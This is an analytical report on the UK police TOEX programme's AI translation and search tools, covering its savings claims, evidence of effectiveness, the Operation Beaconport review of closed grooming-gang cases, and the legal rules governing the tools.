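The August figures come from *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs*, which attributed the savings to 12,500 uses by 13 forces. TOEX's *Q2 2025-26 Evaluation*, which covers the third quarter despite its title, gave a figure of £50 million. The figure for 20 April appears in TOEX's *Evaluation Pack 2025* (2026).

| Date | Savings claimed | Uses of the tools | Hours saved |
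|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | £16.5 million | Not given | Not given |
| 6 August 2025 | Over £20 million | 12,500 | 16,000 |
| End of 2025 | £50 million | 36,052 | Not given |
| Early April 2026 | £56.6 million | 47,763 | Not given |
| 20 April 2026 | £61.09 million | 48,990 | Not given |
| Early July 2026 | £749 million | Not given | 106,362 |

The last total is almost certainly a mistake. To get from £61 million to £749 million in 11 weeks, TOEX would have had to translate about 41 billion characters, 16 times as many as in the whole of 2025-26. The TOEX Programme probably left out a decimal point and meant £74.9 million, which would still be a quick rise but a believable one.

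The total has grown unevenly. It rose by about £30 million in the last five months of 2025 and by less than £7 million in the next three. Then it jumped by £4.5 million within two weeks in April, while the number of uses rose by less than 3%. A few very large translation jobs could explain this pattern.

TOEX calls these sums "saving opportunities". The Home Office left out the second word and presented the money as already saved.

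### How TOEX values a translation

TOEX calculates savings from only two of its tools, Translate and Transcribe. For 2025-26, the TOEX Programme counted £42,683,670 for 2,562,159,937 translated characters and £528,329 for 396,643 transcribed minutes. Dividing the money by the amount of work gives the rates:

£42,683,670 ÷ 2,562,159,937 characters = 1.67p a character

£528,329 ÷ 396,643 minutes = £1.33 a minute

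A six-letter word counts as a saving of 10p, and an hour of audio as £80. Translation makes up almost 99% of the two tools' total of £43.2 million. The other tools add nothing to that total, although officers used them at least 23,527 times that year. An average saving per use would therefore mean very little.

The rate seems to have stayed the same for some time. In mid-2025 TOEX reported savings of £16.5 million when it was approaching a billion characters, which also works out at about 1.7p each. Chinese needs far fewer characters than Romanian to say the same thing, so at a flat rate a Chinese message would count as a smaller saving even if a translator charged more for it.

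A price of 1.7p a character is reasonable for human translation. The best check is the £2,000 that a human translator quoted a police force for the Iraqi text that TOEX (2023) translated for 83p. At the average price TOEX was then paying Microsoft, 83p would cover about 103,000 characters, so the human translator's quote comes to roughly 1.9p a character.

The weakness in TOEX's method is the assumption that, without the tool, the police would have paid a person to translate every character. If a word and its space take up six characters, last year's text ran to about 427 million words. A translator working through 2,500 words a day for 220 days a year would need 776 years to finish it, and no police force would have hired 776 translators to do it in one.

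At TOEX's current rate, the 12.5 million characters translated in Operation Feldspar would count as £208,000 saved. But TOEX doubted that the police would have used an interpreter, and if they wouldn't have, the translation saved them no money.

### Money the police would have spent

Some savings are real. The force that was quoted £2,000 for a job saved almost the whole amount if it would otherwise have paid for the work. An investigator at the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, which investigates the exploitation of workers, dropped off a pen drive at a regional unit on a Friday and had the translation on Monday. The investigator told TOEX that this had saved "substantial" translation costs, but TOEX did not publish the amount.

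In other cases, the alternative was another program. A Derbyshire analyst quoted in TOEX's *Evaluation Pack 2025* (2025) said the force already had a translation tool, though it was "not always very accurate". TOEX may have provided a better translation or a more secure service than that tool, but it did not save the force a translator's fee of 10p a word.

Officers also still need human translators for the messages they want to use as evidence. A force that would have paid for a full translation may now pay for only 50 messages, which saves a lot of money. But if the force would otherwise have left the phone unread, the tool may find 50 important messages and so increase its translation bill.

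### Officers' time

The claimed time savings do not account for the claimed financial savings. The August 2025 figures were £20 million and 16,000 hours, which works out at £1,250 an hour, far more than any detective costs. The hours must be a separate estimate, and TOEX has not published how it calculates them.

The latest figure, 106,362 hours, equals a year's work for about 64 officers, if each works 1,650 hours. At an assumed £30 an hour, that time would be worth £3.2 million, less than a twentieth of the probable £74.9 million. This is a useful amount of police time, but it covers the whole period since the tools came into use.

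The estimated hours saved also grew faster than the use of the tools. They rose more than sixfold between August 2025 and July 2026, while uses roughly quadrupled between August and April. Officers may have started using the tools for larger jobs, or TOEX may have changed how it estimates the time saved.

An hour saved reduces spending only if a force pays for less overtime or employs fewer people. Usually the officer spends the hour on other work, which could be as valuable as visiting a victim or as minor as clearing a backlog of forms. An estimate of the time saved should deduct the time officers spend uploading files, correcting transcripts and reading results. Translating a phone's foreign-language messages adds to officers' work if nobody would otherwise have opened them, because someone now has to search them.

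### Work that would not have happened

The extra work may well be the best reason to have the tools. An Essex detective sergeant told TOEX that without its help, phone downloads and translations in one investigation might have taken over a year, "if at all". If one of those phones contained the address of a flat where men were abusing a child, reading it a year late would be a serious failure, even though the force would have spent nothing by leaving it unread.

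*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guide to judging public spending, defines social value as including security, justice and people's wellbeing, as well as financial returns. The Home Office could therefore justify the tools even if they saved no money.

Character counts are a poor measure of that benefit, however, because a year of messages about football adds far more to TOEX's total than a single line naming a victim. A better measure would be what officers found, such as the number of phones whose translated messages led them to a child they had not known about.

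Speed can matter in court too. A detective constable in South Wales needed a quick translation after a late defence statement delayed the pre-trial hearings at which two young victims were to be cross-examined on video. The constable hoped it would let the court rebook those hearings, so that the victims would not be questioned during the trial itself. TOEX values that translation at 1.67p a character, the same as any other.

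### The Open Innovation evaluation

The most useful independent evidence on these two tools is the evaluation that the Home Office's AI team commissioned from Open Innovation. The evaluator was probably the Open Innovation Team (2025), a government consultancy unit that charges departments for its projects. If so, it was independent of TOEX but not of the government.

The Home Office does not appear to have published the report, so outsiders have to rely on TOEX's summary. The evaluators put a market value on the translated material and drew on users' experience. The summary omits how many forces or officers they studied, how they chose them, and whether the study included a comparison with forces that lacked the tools.

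The evaluators found that Translate had a net benefit of £8,200 to £231,600 per force, depending on how much the force used it. They estimated that it saved TOEX's own teams, which used it much more, over £14 million in the year to February 2025. They also concluded that much of the material would not have been translated without the tool. This supports the claim that Translate improves investigations but undermines the use of market prices to measure savings.

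The force figures are small by TOEX's standards. At 1.67p a character, the highest figure, £231,600, represents about 13.9 million characters. That is only slightly more than the text in Operation Feldspar, so a single large investigation could put a force at the top of the range. The lowest figure represents fewer than 500,000 characters.

The range also casts doubt on how the Home Office presented the £20 million. If all 13 forces had matched the highest figure, their combined benefit would have been about £3 million. The figures do not cover exactly the same period, but most of the £20 million probably came from TOEX's own regional and national teams.

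Transcribe saved time and money when used by officers who had previously typed up their own interviews, but it raised costs where forces used it to replace typists, because the work moved to better-paid officers. TOEX reasonably attributed the higher costs to how forces had introduced the tool, not to the tool itself, but the forces still had to pay them.

Suppose, using invented wages and times, that a typist earning £15 an hour takes four hours to type up an hour-long interview, which costs £60. With Transcribe, a detective who costs £30 an hour spends two and a half hours checking and correcting the transcript, which costs £75. The work takes less time but costs £15 more. If the detective had previously spent four hours typing it, for £120, the tool would save £45. TOEX's method would count £80 saved in both cases.

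However, £1.33 a minute may undervalue some difficult recordings. TOEX would count a saving of £40 for a half-hour interview, even if it would take a typist a whole day to transcribe. A typist on the minimum wage earns more than that in a day.

The evaluators made six recommendations to the Home Office. Four were about using the tools more effectively within forces, and others were about stable funding and connecting the tools with outside companies' products. TOEX did not publish the full list.

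A government evaluation of the tools should be easier to find, because departments must register every evaluation they carry out or commission and should publish them all, according to *Evaluation Registry FAQs* (2024). The Home Office has published an evaluation of other AI tools. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers one program that summarises asylum interviews and another that finds country policy information.

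### Crest Advisory's estimates

An earlier set of savings figures concerns TOEX's analysts, not its software. TOEX's leaders commissioned Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, in February 2021. Over two years, Crest spoke to around 75 people inside and outside the programme and used data from TOEX and its partners.

Crest Advisory developed its own evaluation framework but consulted the TOEX national team and a panel of experts. Its *Building the evidence base for a programme tackling organised exploitation* (2023) quotes a satisfied client who said the consultants had been "developing it with us". That kind of partnership helps improve a new programme, but it makes the consultants' own valuation of the results less reassuring.

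In January 2023 Crest reported that TOEX had "uncovered" £156.3 million a year in social and economic costs from exploitation, according to TOEX's announcement. This is an estimate of the harm done by criminal groups that the police would otherwise have missed. Finding such a group saves this money only if the police then stop the exploitation, and even then most of the benefit goes to victims and society.

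One case, Operation Volvox, accounts for £52 million, a third of the total. It concerned a group suspected of forcing vulnerable Eastern Europeans to work on building sites. Investigators identified ten victims of labour exploitation, and Crest valued the reduction in their exploitation at £4,358 a day, or about £1.6 million a year. At that rate, reaching £52 million would take almost 33 years, so that figure must include a lot of other harm. TOEX did not specify that harm in its announcement. The estimated saving in staff costs on the case was £4,044.

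Crest classed £30.8 million of the £156.3 million as "cashable". In public finance, cashable savings are normally money that an organisation can take out of a budget and spend on something else. TOEX did not say whose budget had fallen.

The estimate for police resources was much lower, at £1.27 million a year. Crest compared the time TOEX took to identify and score threats with the time the same work would have taken without it. A TOEX programme leaflet says this stage was 80% faster with TOEX's support. The time saved was worth £43,943 per threat, which implies about 29 threats a year.

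TOEX's next estimate was £6.59 million for 2022-23, or £67,286 per threat. The number of threats had therefore risen to about 98, which explains most of the increase. TOEX said it had saved "358 days of resourcing" by an analyst or intelligence officer and a researcher, but did not make clear whether this was for each threat or for all of them. The figure must be for each threat, because a total of 358 days would work out at over £18,000 a day.

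That makes the £6.59 million a generous estimate. It assumes that without TOEX, two people would have worked on each of the 98 threats for almost another year. Regional units short of analysts would probably have set some of those cases aside, so part of this saving is also for work that would not have happened. TOEX separately estimated the benefits of focusing its staff on exploitation at £747,619, by applying a 10% saving from a 2010 Deloitte study to its own staffing costs rather than measuring the saving directly.

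Crest finished this work before TOEX launched the Capabilities Environment in late 2023, so neither of the large Crest figures measures the savings from today's software. According to TOEX, Crest wrote in its final report that the early tools had shown "significant value and efficiency".

### Savings and the budget

If TOEX's £43.2 million in savings for 2025-26 were all cash, the programme would have saved 4.7 times its budget for the year, which was £9.226 million according to Jones's figures. The actual cash saving depends on how much of the text police would otherwise have paid people to translate.

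| Share police would have paid for | Translation fees avoided in 2025-26 |
|---|---|
| 1% | £0.4 million |
| 5% | £2.1 million |
| 20% | £8.5 million |
| 50% | £21.3 million |
| 100% | £42.7 million |

The share would have to be about 22% for translation alone to cover the whole budget. That threshold is demanding, because the budget mainly pays for analysts, whose work is valuable in other ways. At 1%, the avoided fees would roughly match the £426,000 the Home Office spent on extending the tools to every force, but that sum excludes what TOEX spent on building and running the platform, so 1% is too low a threshold.

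Forces use the tools free of charge, so even a small benefit looks worthwhile to them. Whether the tools are worthwhile for taxpayers also depends on the Home Office's costs. Judging that would require TOEX to publish its spending on developers, hosting, security and support separately from its spending on analysts.

It would also need a baseline, a record of what forces spent on translators and typists before they had the tools. If the savings were close to £43 million a year, they should show up as lower spending on translation. The College of Policing's *Measuring benefits* says large benefits may justify a full baseline and continuing checks, and advises organisations to track "disbenefits" as well. One example here is the extra cost of officers doing typists' work.

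The government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* recommends testing the main assumptions under best, middle and worst cases, and avoiding overlap between benefits. TOEX risks counting the same work twice if it includes both a translator's fee for reading the messages on a phone and the hours an officer would have spent on them.

TOEX could resolve the biggest uncertainty by asking officers, each time they upload a file, what they would have done without the tool. The options could be paying a translator, using another program, translating only part of the material or leaving it unread. TOEX would then need to weight the answers by the number of characters, because one huge file can contain more text than hundreds of small ones. Officers might sometimes guess wrong, but their answers would be a better guide than assuming that every file would otherwise have gone to a paid translator.

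## Have the tools helped to catch offenders and reopen closed cases?

TOEX's staff have helped the police arrest offenders and find children at risk, and forces now use TOEX software to submit closed cases to the national review, Operation Beaconport. It is much less clear how much the software contributed to the arrests, because TOEX mostly counts the effects of its analysts and tools together. The National Crime Agency does not appear to have publicly reported any arrests or charges from reopened cases.

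National crime figures are also weak evidence of whether the tools have helped. In May 2026 the Home Office cited 10,693 prosecutions and 8,681 convictions for child sexual offences in the previous year, which it called record levels. But those figures cover all child sexual offences, not just those by grooming gangs, and most of that year had passed before every force had the tools.

### Risk scores

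The best available comparison of exploitation cases with and without TOEX support is in the TOEX Programme's end-of-year evaluation for 2025-26. It uses risk scores from MoRiLE (Management of Risk in Law Enforcement), a method British police use to rank threats. Officers score a suspect or criminal group on the harm they could cause, how likely that harm is, and how well the police can respond. TOEX treats a fall of more than 50 points as a sign that the police have disrupted the threat.

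| | TOEX-supported cases | Other exploitation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first large fall, since 2021 | 233 days | 283 days |
| Average size of large falls, since 2021 | 216 points | 128 points |
| Average time to first large fall, 2025-26 | 133 days | 122 days |
| Average size of large falls, 2025-26 | 208 points | 116 points |

Over the whole period, TOEX's cases reached a large fall 50 days sooner on average, but in 2025-26 they took 11 days longer. The overall average includes 2025-26, so the lead must come from earlier years, when few or no forces had the software.

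The 11-day difference may be due to chance. TOEX recorded 61 falls of any size that year, averaging 114 points. For the large falls to average 208, there must have been 25 to 33 of them. If the times typically varied by 100 days around the average, chance could easily shift the average of 30 cases by 18 days.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the cases at random. Forces ask TOEX for help with particular investigations, and TOEX finds others itself. TOEX will look slower than it is if forces mainly refer complicated cases, and faster if they refer cases that already have a senior detective and a large team. The larger falls in scores may also reflect which cases TOEX took, because a gang with a score of 500 can drop by 200 points when the police arrest its leader, but a lone suspect with a score of 180 cannot. TOEX limited the comparison to exploitation cases, but it did not publish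 the starting scores.

It also did not explain which start date it used for the other cases. Its chart counts days from the date TOEX took on the case, and the other cases have no such date. If TOEX typically joined an investigation two months after it began, and the other cases were counted from the start of the investigation, that difference alone would account for the 50 days.

Even a falling score can be hard to interpret, because the police may have arrested someone or may have learned that the threat was smaller than they feared. The score may also rise after good work, if an analyst finds more victims. Of the 219 assessments of TOEX-supported operations in 2025-26, 124 showed no change and 34 an increase.

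None of this evidence separates the effect of the software from that of the analysts. Some forces had access to the tools months before others, so the Home Office could still use old records to compare exploitation cases in forces that joined early with cases in forces that joined late. The comparison would be imperfect, since keen forces probably joined first, but it would come closer to measuring the effect of the tools.

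### What a disruption counts

TOEX had recorded 1,319 disruptions in 285 operations by April 2026, including 423 disruptions in the previous year. A disruption is a police record that an action has affected a criminal group, person or threat. The action can be an arrest, but it can also be passing information to another force or improving what a force can do. TOEX counts disruptions it led and those where it supported another agency, so the same arrest can appear in both TOEX's record and the local force's.

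The rule for software is even looser. TOEX may record one disruption for each app in each force, on the grounds that the app has added to the force's capability. It could record one whether a force used Translate to find a trafficking network or only to translate a few harmless messages. This part of the total therefore measures access to the tools more than results.

TOEX attributes 118 disruptions to its apps and says this is 11% of the total, but 118 is about 9% of the total of 1,319. TOEX may have mistakenly divided by 1,040, the number of disruptions in cases concerning violence against women and girls, which would give 11%. The figures for individual apps add up to 117, not 118.

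The number of disruptions recorded for each app bears little relation to how much officers use it. In 2025-26 officers used Wing-It, the flight search tool, more than four times as often as DART, but TOEX recorded seven disruptions for Wing-It and 11 for DART. ICE, the tool built to spot missed reports of child sexual exploitation, does not appear on the list of disruptions.

The count also misses some new users. Forces can now open the apps without asking TOEX, so TOEX often does not hear about the first use. TOEX is designing a way to find recent users in its audit data and ask them what happened. Their answers could be more useful than the disruption count if TOEX also asked about arrests, charges and children found.

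Since 2021 TOEX has identified 43 organised crime groups and made 1,210 safeguarding referrals, in which staff pass on concerns about a person at risk. Eight of the groups and 307 of the referrals date from 2025-26. These figures don't show what happened to the groups or the people referred. In 2025-26 TOEX also closed 45 cases that its own staff had identified. Six of them had led to disruptions, and 16 had no recorded outcome because of poor data or recording problems.

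### Analysts and software in two investigations

The first of TOEX's two most relevant case studies, Operation 60 in the North West, began when a local child exploitation team asked TOEX to analyse call data between a 15-year-old girl and a man it suspected of sexual communication with her. TOEX staff then identified the people behind several social media accounts used for sexual conversations with children, and passed their names to the police forces covering their home areas.

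Police arrested eight people in six force areas for offences including sexual communication with a child and possessing indecent images. Seven had been unknown to the police. TOEX also found that a man on bail in Scotland for child sex offences was using a social media account in breach of his conditions, and prepared evidence to support his arrest.

This is a very good result from a request about one suspect's calls. But the published account doesn't mention any of TOEX's apps, and the crucial step was linking online accounts to real people, which can involve requests to companies and lengthy research. TOEX recorded 19 disruptions in this operation, more than twice the number of arrests. The published account doesn't describe the suspects as a group, so the men may have offended separately online.

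Operation 69, in the South East, was much closer to what people mean by a grooming gang, although the suspects were young. Police were investigating a small group of males aged 14 to 19 over the sexual exploitation of girls aged 13 to 16. The suspects took girls to hotels, often when the girls were incapacitated by alcohol or drugs, and filmed the abuse to blackmail them into silence.

In this case TOEX staff did use their software. They ran Scan Assist, which picks out names and other details from police reports, to expand and add detail to what they had found on police systems. TOEX identified 27 vulnerable people whom the force had not known about and referred them for safeguarding. It also submitted 21 intelligence reports, which let the force link suspects who had been unconnected in its records.

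Scan Assist may have found some of those people and links, or the analysts may have found them by reading the same reports. TOEX credits the app with developing the material but does not say which of the 27 came from it. Analysts also had to find the reports and decide who was at risk. TOEX reported no arrests or charges in Operation 69, so the operation's success so far has been in protecting people and guiding the investigation.

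Other cases with clear outcomes also depended heavily on analysts. In London, police were searching for a vulnerable 15-year-old girl whom two men had driven away from her care home. TOEX advised the missing persons team on which phone data to request. The data led officers to the girl more than two weeks after she disappeared, and they arrested the man she was with. In south Wales, the victims of a man who used children to sell drugs would not give evidence, so TOEX researched the victims. A court convicted the man of drug and modern slavery offences and jailed him for seven years.

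In another Welsh case, in which the victims were adults, TOEX translated the contents of a suspect's devices and found regular messages about sex work between him and a woman in Spain. Staff mapped a criminal group that the police had not known about, and the National Crime Agency took over the investigation.

TOEX chose to publish these cases. They show that its help can matter a great deal in a single investigation, but a typical case may well be less dramatic.

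### Which closed cases Beaconport covers

Operation Beaconport uses TOEX's software for a different purpose. The minister Jess Phillips said in a written answer of 9 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026), that the government held no figure for how many group-based cases the police and prosecutors had dropped in the previous decade. The operation therefore had to start by asking 43 forces to search their own records.

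The National Crime Agency told forces to refer a case if it met all of these conditions:

- someone made an allegation of a sexual offence between 1 January 2010 and 31 March 2025
- there were two or more suspects, and the police had not identified them as dead
- there were one or more victims
- the offences involved physical contact
- the police or the Crown Prosecution Service decided to take no further action
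- no independent body had reviewed the case, and the victim had not already used the right to a review

The period is about five years longer than the one Casey recommended. Some press reports, including LBC's *First eight closed grooming gang cases to be reopened*, mistakenly say that a case needs more than one victim to qualify. That requirement would exclude the case of a girl whom several men abused if she was the only known victim.

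A search for cases with two or more suspects could still miss a girl who described several men if an officer recorded only one. The search conditions also let in many cases that have nothing to do with street grooming gangs, such as abuse by two relatives. In a letter to the London Assembly, the Metropolitan Police's Deputy Assistant Commissioner Kevin Southworth (2026) estimated that fewer than 1% of the force's live child sexual abuse and exploitation cases were close to the public idea of a grooming gang. The share among closed cases may differ.

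Twenty-three forces had referred 1,273 cases by 5 November 2025. The National Crime Agency gave priority to the 236 that involved allegations of rape. The same day, its director general used powers under the Crime and Courts Act to formally instruct every force in England and Wales to take part, with common standards for the data and the reviews.

Early reviews had already found serious mistakes. Ross reported in *Grooming gang investigations dropped by police because of ‘potentially human error’* that the agency's Nigel Leary said officers had identified lines of enquiry but not followed them. In some cases, he said, they had also failed to take victims' accounts properly or to pursue suspects as he would have expected. He thought it was too early to say whether there had been misconduct. The agency found these faults by reviewing files that forces had sent in, months before TOEX's data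 system was ready.

### TOEX's data system

Agreeing on what data to collect took longer than building the system to collect it. According to the TOEX Programme's *TOEX Update on Operation Beaconport* (2026), workshops between October 2025 and January 2026 settled which details forces should submit. This was difficult because forces record the same things in different ways. TOEX then started work in January on an application for entering the data, and forces began using it at the start of March.

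| Stage | TOEX software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding closed cases | Application for submitting case details, in use since March 2026 | Officers in each force search their records and apply the conditions |
| Reviewing them | Module for examining submissions and requesting case files, shown to reviewers in June 2026 | Reviewers decide whether the police or prosecutors were right to close the case |
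| Looking for national patterns | Charts and analysis, still to be designed in June 2026 | National Crime Agency analysts combine the submissions with current police data |
| Reinvestigating | No published role | Detectives follow up evidence, mostly in local forces |

Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the first two parts use AI. They are closer to a shared filing system than to software that finds offenders. That may be what the operation needed, since asking every force the same questions makes it possible to count and compare cases.

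In London, officers still had to review thousands of reports after the first search. In November 2025 the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told the London Assembly that a data search had found about 9,000 closed cases that might qualify. Officers had checked 2,200 of them and kept about 1,200, according to the BBC's *Met investigating 'tens of grooming gang cases'*. By June 2026 the force had examined around 12,000 reports and passed more than 4,000 to the National Crime Agency, according to IBTimes UK's *Sadiq Khan's 'No Indication' Grooming Gang Claim Back Under Scrutiny*. Officers had therefore ruled out about two-thirds of the reports they examined.

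TOEX's software could become more useful when the analysis is ready. If two forces each closed a case in which the victim named the same man, they may not have known about each other's cases. A national collection could reveal the link and give detectives a reason to reopen both cases, though it could also produce false links, as Scan Assist does.

### Results so far

In June 2026 the National Crime Agency announced that it had told forces to reopen closed cases from eight areas because they might have viable lines of enquiry. LBC called these the "first eight" cases, but the agency had counted areas, not cases, so there may have been more than eight cases. London was not among the eight areas. On 14 July Southworth wrote that Beaconport had not yet returned any cases to his force.

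By then forces had submitted data on tens of thousands of investigations. All forces had taken part, according to Rape Crisis England & Wales' *RCEW welcomes Police decision to reinvestigate closed “grooming gangs” cases*. Police may never reopen most of those investigations. Some will not meet the conditions, and in others the original decision may have been right or the evidence may be gone.

The data collection led to new cases of suspected offending in four force areas, which local forces are now investigating. This is the most encouraging result for the data system, but the agency has not explained how it found the cases. TOEX had not yet designed its analysis in June, so either the agency's own analysts or officers going through the records probably found them. The new system may have helped by bringing the information together.

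On 8 October 2026 the police opened a website, I Am Ready, where survivors can ask for a review of a closed case. Its questions direct each person to Beaconport or one of two other review schemes, according to the National Crime Agency's *New website launched for victims and survivors of child sexual abuse*. Survivors can give as much or as little detail as they like, save their answers and return later. The site's home page, *Victims and survivors of non-recent child sexual abuse*, has a button for leaving quickly in case someone else comes into the room.

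Specially trained officers compare what survivors write with the cases that forces have submitted. This could help check the police searches. If a survivor describes a case from 2014 that meets every condition but her force never referred it, the force's search missed it and may have missed others. The agency has not yet published how many people have used the site or how many missed cases their accounts have revealed.

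Survivors also have a say in whether detectives reinvestigate. If a survivor says no, officers still assess whether the accused person is a danger to anyone else, and may pursue a prosecution if they find credible evidence. Contacting people about abuse from ten years ago takes time and care, and search tools can't speed it up much.

The October announcement gives no new total for reopened cases and mentions no arrests, charges or convictions. That is not surprising so soon. Leary warned in 2025 that reopened cases could take years to reach court. Places where offences happened may no longer exist, witnesses may have moved away, and there will often be no forensic evidence.

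### Money and detectives

Local forces will carry out most reinvestigations, supervised by National Crime Agency officers, and this worries the Metropolitan Police. In November 2025 Rowley expected "maybe 2,000 or 3,000 cases" in London to be considered for reinvestigation. His force already recorded about 2,000 sexual offences a month, roughly half of them child sexual abuse, so the old cases could add two or three months' worth of child abuse investigations. He told the Assembly that handling both old and current cases would require more money and more specialist officers. Without them, current victims would have to wait while detectives worked on old cases.

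The force has also shrunk by nearly 10%, from 34,523 officers in April 2023 to 31,181 in March 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Funding a decline in Met officer numbers* (2026). Its funding rose over the same period, so more money does not guarantee more detectives. The Assembly has passed a motion asking the government to give the force the resources to review the 9,000 cases.

The government's main reply is the £38 million for Beaconport. Rowley first gave his warning six months before the Home Office announced that money, so he was not judging the amount, but IBTimes UK repeated the warning in June 2026. The Home Office does not appear to have published how much each force will get, so nobody outside government can yet check whether the money is enough for the work.

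Police leaders also expect Beaconport to improve current investigations. Richard Fewkes of the National Police Chiefs' Council said it would leave forces with a lasting way of working. By June 2026, the operation had trained more than 800 officers in dealing with victims, with hundreds more to follow over the summer. This training could help victims who report abuse now as much as those whose cases were closed years ago. However, it does not add detectives, and it takes officers away from their cases while they train.

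Rape Crisis England & Wales welcomed the reopened cases but asked for long-term funding for specialist support services, which survivors may need whether or not they go back to the police. A review that contacts thousands of people is likely to increase demand for those services.

### Search speed or investigators?

Beaconport is short of both technology and people. Inspectors told the National Crime Agency to strengthen its IT urgently and graded it as "requires improvement" for building its workforce, according to Parallel Parliament's *HMICFRS Inspection Report* (2026).

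Suppose that 10,000 closed cases qualify, that reviewing each one takes two working days, and that each reopened case takes one detective a year. These numbers are invented, since the agency has not published real ones. With 220 working days in a year, the work would come to:

| Share of cases reopened | Years of work on reviews | Years of work on reinvestigations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 | 200 | 291 |
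| 5% | 91 | 500 | 591 |
| 10% | 91 | 1,000 | 1,091 |

If an investigator costs £65,000 a year, £38 million pays for about 585 years of work, slightly less than the operation would need if it reopened 5% of the cases. Software that halved the time for reviews would save about 45 years of work, but reopening 10% of the cases would add 500. Unless very few cases reopened, the number of detectives would limit the operation more than the time spent on reviews. A better search might make the shortage of detectives worse by finding more cases worth investigating.

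The tools could also shorten the reinvestigations. Transcribe could turn old interview recordings into searchable text, and Scan Assist could look for links in old reports. In the middle row, cutting reinvestigation time by 10% would save 50 years of work, slightly more than would be saved by halving the time spent on reviews. But officers would still have to find witnesses and interview suspects. A case from 2011 may also have no phone data to search, and much of what Leary described was work that officers knew about but had not done.

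Search speed can matter much more in current cases. LBC reported that in the Southampton investigation, local policing teams were monitoring the suspects' bail conditions while officers reviewed the seized phones. Each week of waiting therefore also takes up police time. Quick translation and good search could shorten the wait if there are enough detectives to act on the results.

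## What rules govern the tools, in investigations and in court?

No statute deals specifically with AI in criminal proceedings in England and Wales. *United Kingdom*, a country profile from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, lists older laws on police powers, equality and data protection that may apply. Chief constables decide when and how their forces use AI and must comply with those laws, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). A force is therefore responsible for how it uses TOEX's tools, even though it did not build or buy them.

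Different rules apply as data moves from a phone to a courtroom. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells the police that several men have abused her. Her phone holds three years of messages, and she writes to her friends in Romanian. Officers later arrest one of the men and seize his phone.

### Taking data from a phone

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 governs how officers can take data from the girl's phone. Section 37 lets them copy data from a phone if its user has voluntarily handed it over and agreed to the copying. In a criminal investigation, they must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and the extraction must be necessary and proportionate. They must also consider whether they would collect other information. If they would, they can go ahead only if there is no other reasonably practicable way to get what they need.

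If the girl says that one man messaged her between March and June, a copy of that conversation may be enough. Copying all three years, including her photographs and her messages to a counsellor, would need a much stronger reason.

Officers must not put undue pressure on her to agree. Section 39 requires them to give written notice of what they are looking for, why they want it and how they will deal with it. The notice must also make clear that she can refuse and that the police will not end the investigation merely because she does. At 15 she cannot agree on her own, so a parent or guardian normally decides, or a representative of the care authority if she is in care. Officers must still find out her views if they reasonably can. These sections do not mention AI, but because the notice must explain how the police will deal with her messages, it should arguably mention that software will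 translate and search them.

The Act followed a long dispute over police searches of victims' phones. Forces introduced a standard form for these searches in February 2019 and replaced it with an interim version in September 2020, according to *Police replace processing notice used to obtain agreement from victims and witnesses* (2020) from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). Victims' groups had objected to the original form. In the NPCC's *Police and prosecutors invite victim groups to discuss concerns*, police and prosecutors defended their approach as "necessary and proportionate" but asked the groups to help with the next version.

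Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers who are lawfully searching the man's home can seize his phone without his agreement if they reasonably believe it is evidence of an offence and that someone might otherwise hide or destroy it. But the phone also holds messages from his relatives and workmates, and perhaps from other girls, none of whom have been asked to agree.

### Processing the data

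Once the police have data from either phone, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies to it. The police must have a specific law enforcement purpose for using personal data, keep it accurate and secure, and hold it no longer than necessary. Information about someone's ethnicity, health or sex life has extra protection. Without the person's consent, the police can use it only if doing so is "strictly necessary" and meets a further legal condition. Many of the messages in a child exploitation case will contain such information.

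Section 38 requires the police, as far as possible, to separate facts from personal assessments and to distinguish between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and witnesses. If a tool that draws links between people finds the same number on two phones, the match is a fact, but the conclusion that the owners are working together is an assessment. A chart that shows a girl and her abuser as identical dots joined by a line can easily blur both distinctions, so an analyst needs to label it carefully.

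The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Part 3 in two relevant ways. First, it gave the police more freedom to let software alone make decisions with serious adverse effects on someone, which previously required specific legal authority. The police must tell the person, who can then contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, and there are exceptions to protect investigations.

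None of TOEX's tools is meant to make such decisions. ICE, for example, prompts staff to reread a report that may concern child sexual exploitation, and the staff decide whether to flag it. The safeguards for automated decisions therefore don't apply as long as the human involvement is "meaningful". It probably would be if an officer read the whole report and disagreed with some of the alerts, but it might not be if the officer accepted every alert after a two-second glance.

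The 2025 Act also removed the duty to log a justification for consulting or disclosing personal data, though police systems must still record who did so and when. If an officer looks up a neighbour, the log may include the search but no reason for it. An investigator could still ask the officer for a reason, but only after noticing the search.

### From a lead to evidence

TOEX describes Translate as a tool for triage and intelligence. In the invented case, a detective might search the translated messages, find "he took us to the hotel by the station", and ask the hotel for its booking records and CCTV. The translation is needed only to find that lead. If it was wrong, the detective has wasted an afternoon, and the hotel's records should show the mistake.

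In court, the original Romanian message is the evidence. To show it to a jury, prosecutors normally need a qualified translator to produce an English version and make a statement about it. The defence can then question the translator about a slang word or an ambiguous pronoun, which it cannot do with Microsoft's software. An officer who doesn't read Romanian cannot vouch for the software's translation either.

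Transcribe's output is more likely to reach court because officers can use it to fill in the record of an interview. The police will usually film the girl's interview, and under section 27 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 the judge can allow the film to serve as her main evidence, so that she does not have to repeat it live. The transcript helps the lawyers prepare and the jury follow, but the film remains the evidence. An officer should check the transcript against the recording before prosecutors rely on it. The two sides can then agree the wording or play any disputed passage in court.

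An unchecked transcript can do harm long before a trial. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge may read the transcript without watching two hours of film. If the software has dropped the "not" from "he did not take me to that flat", the girl may appear to contradict herself, and the prosecutor could decide not to charge.

Luck reported in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* in October 2026 that judicial advice says a real person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. This is stricter than a general promise of human oversight. For a machine translation, it would seem to require someone who can read the original.

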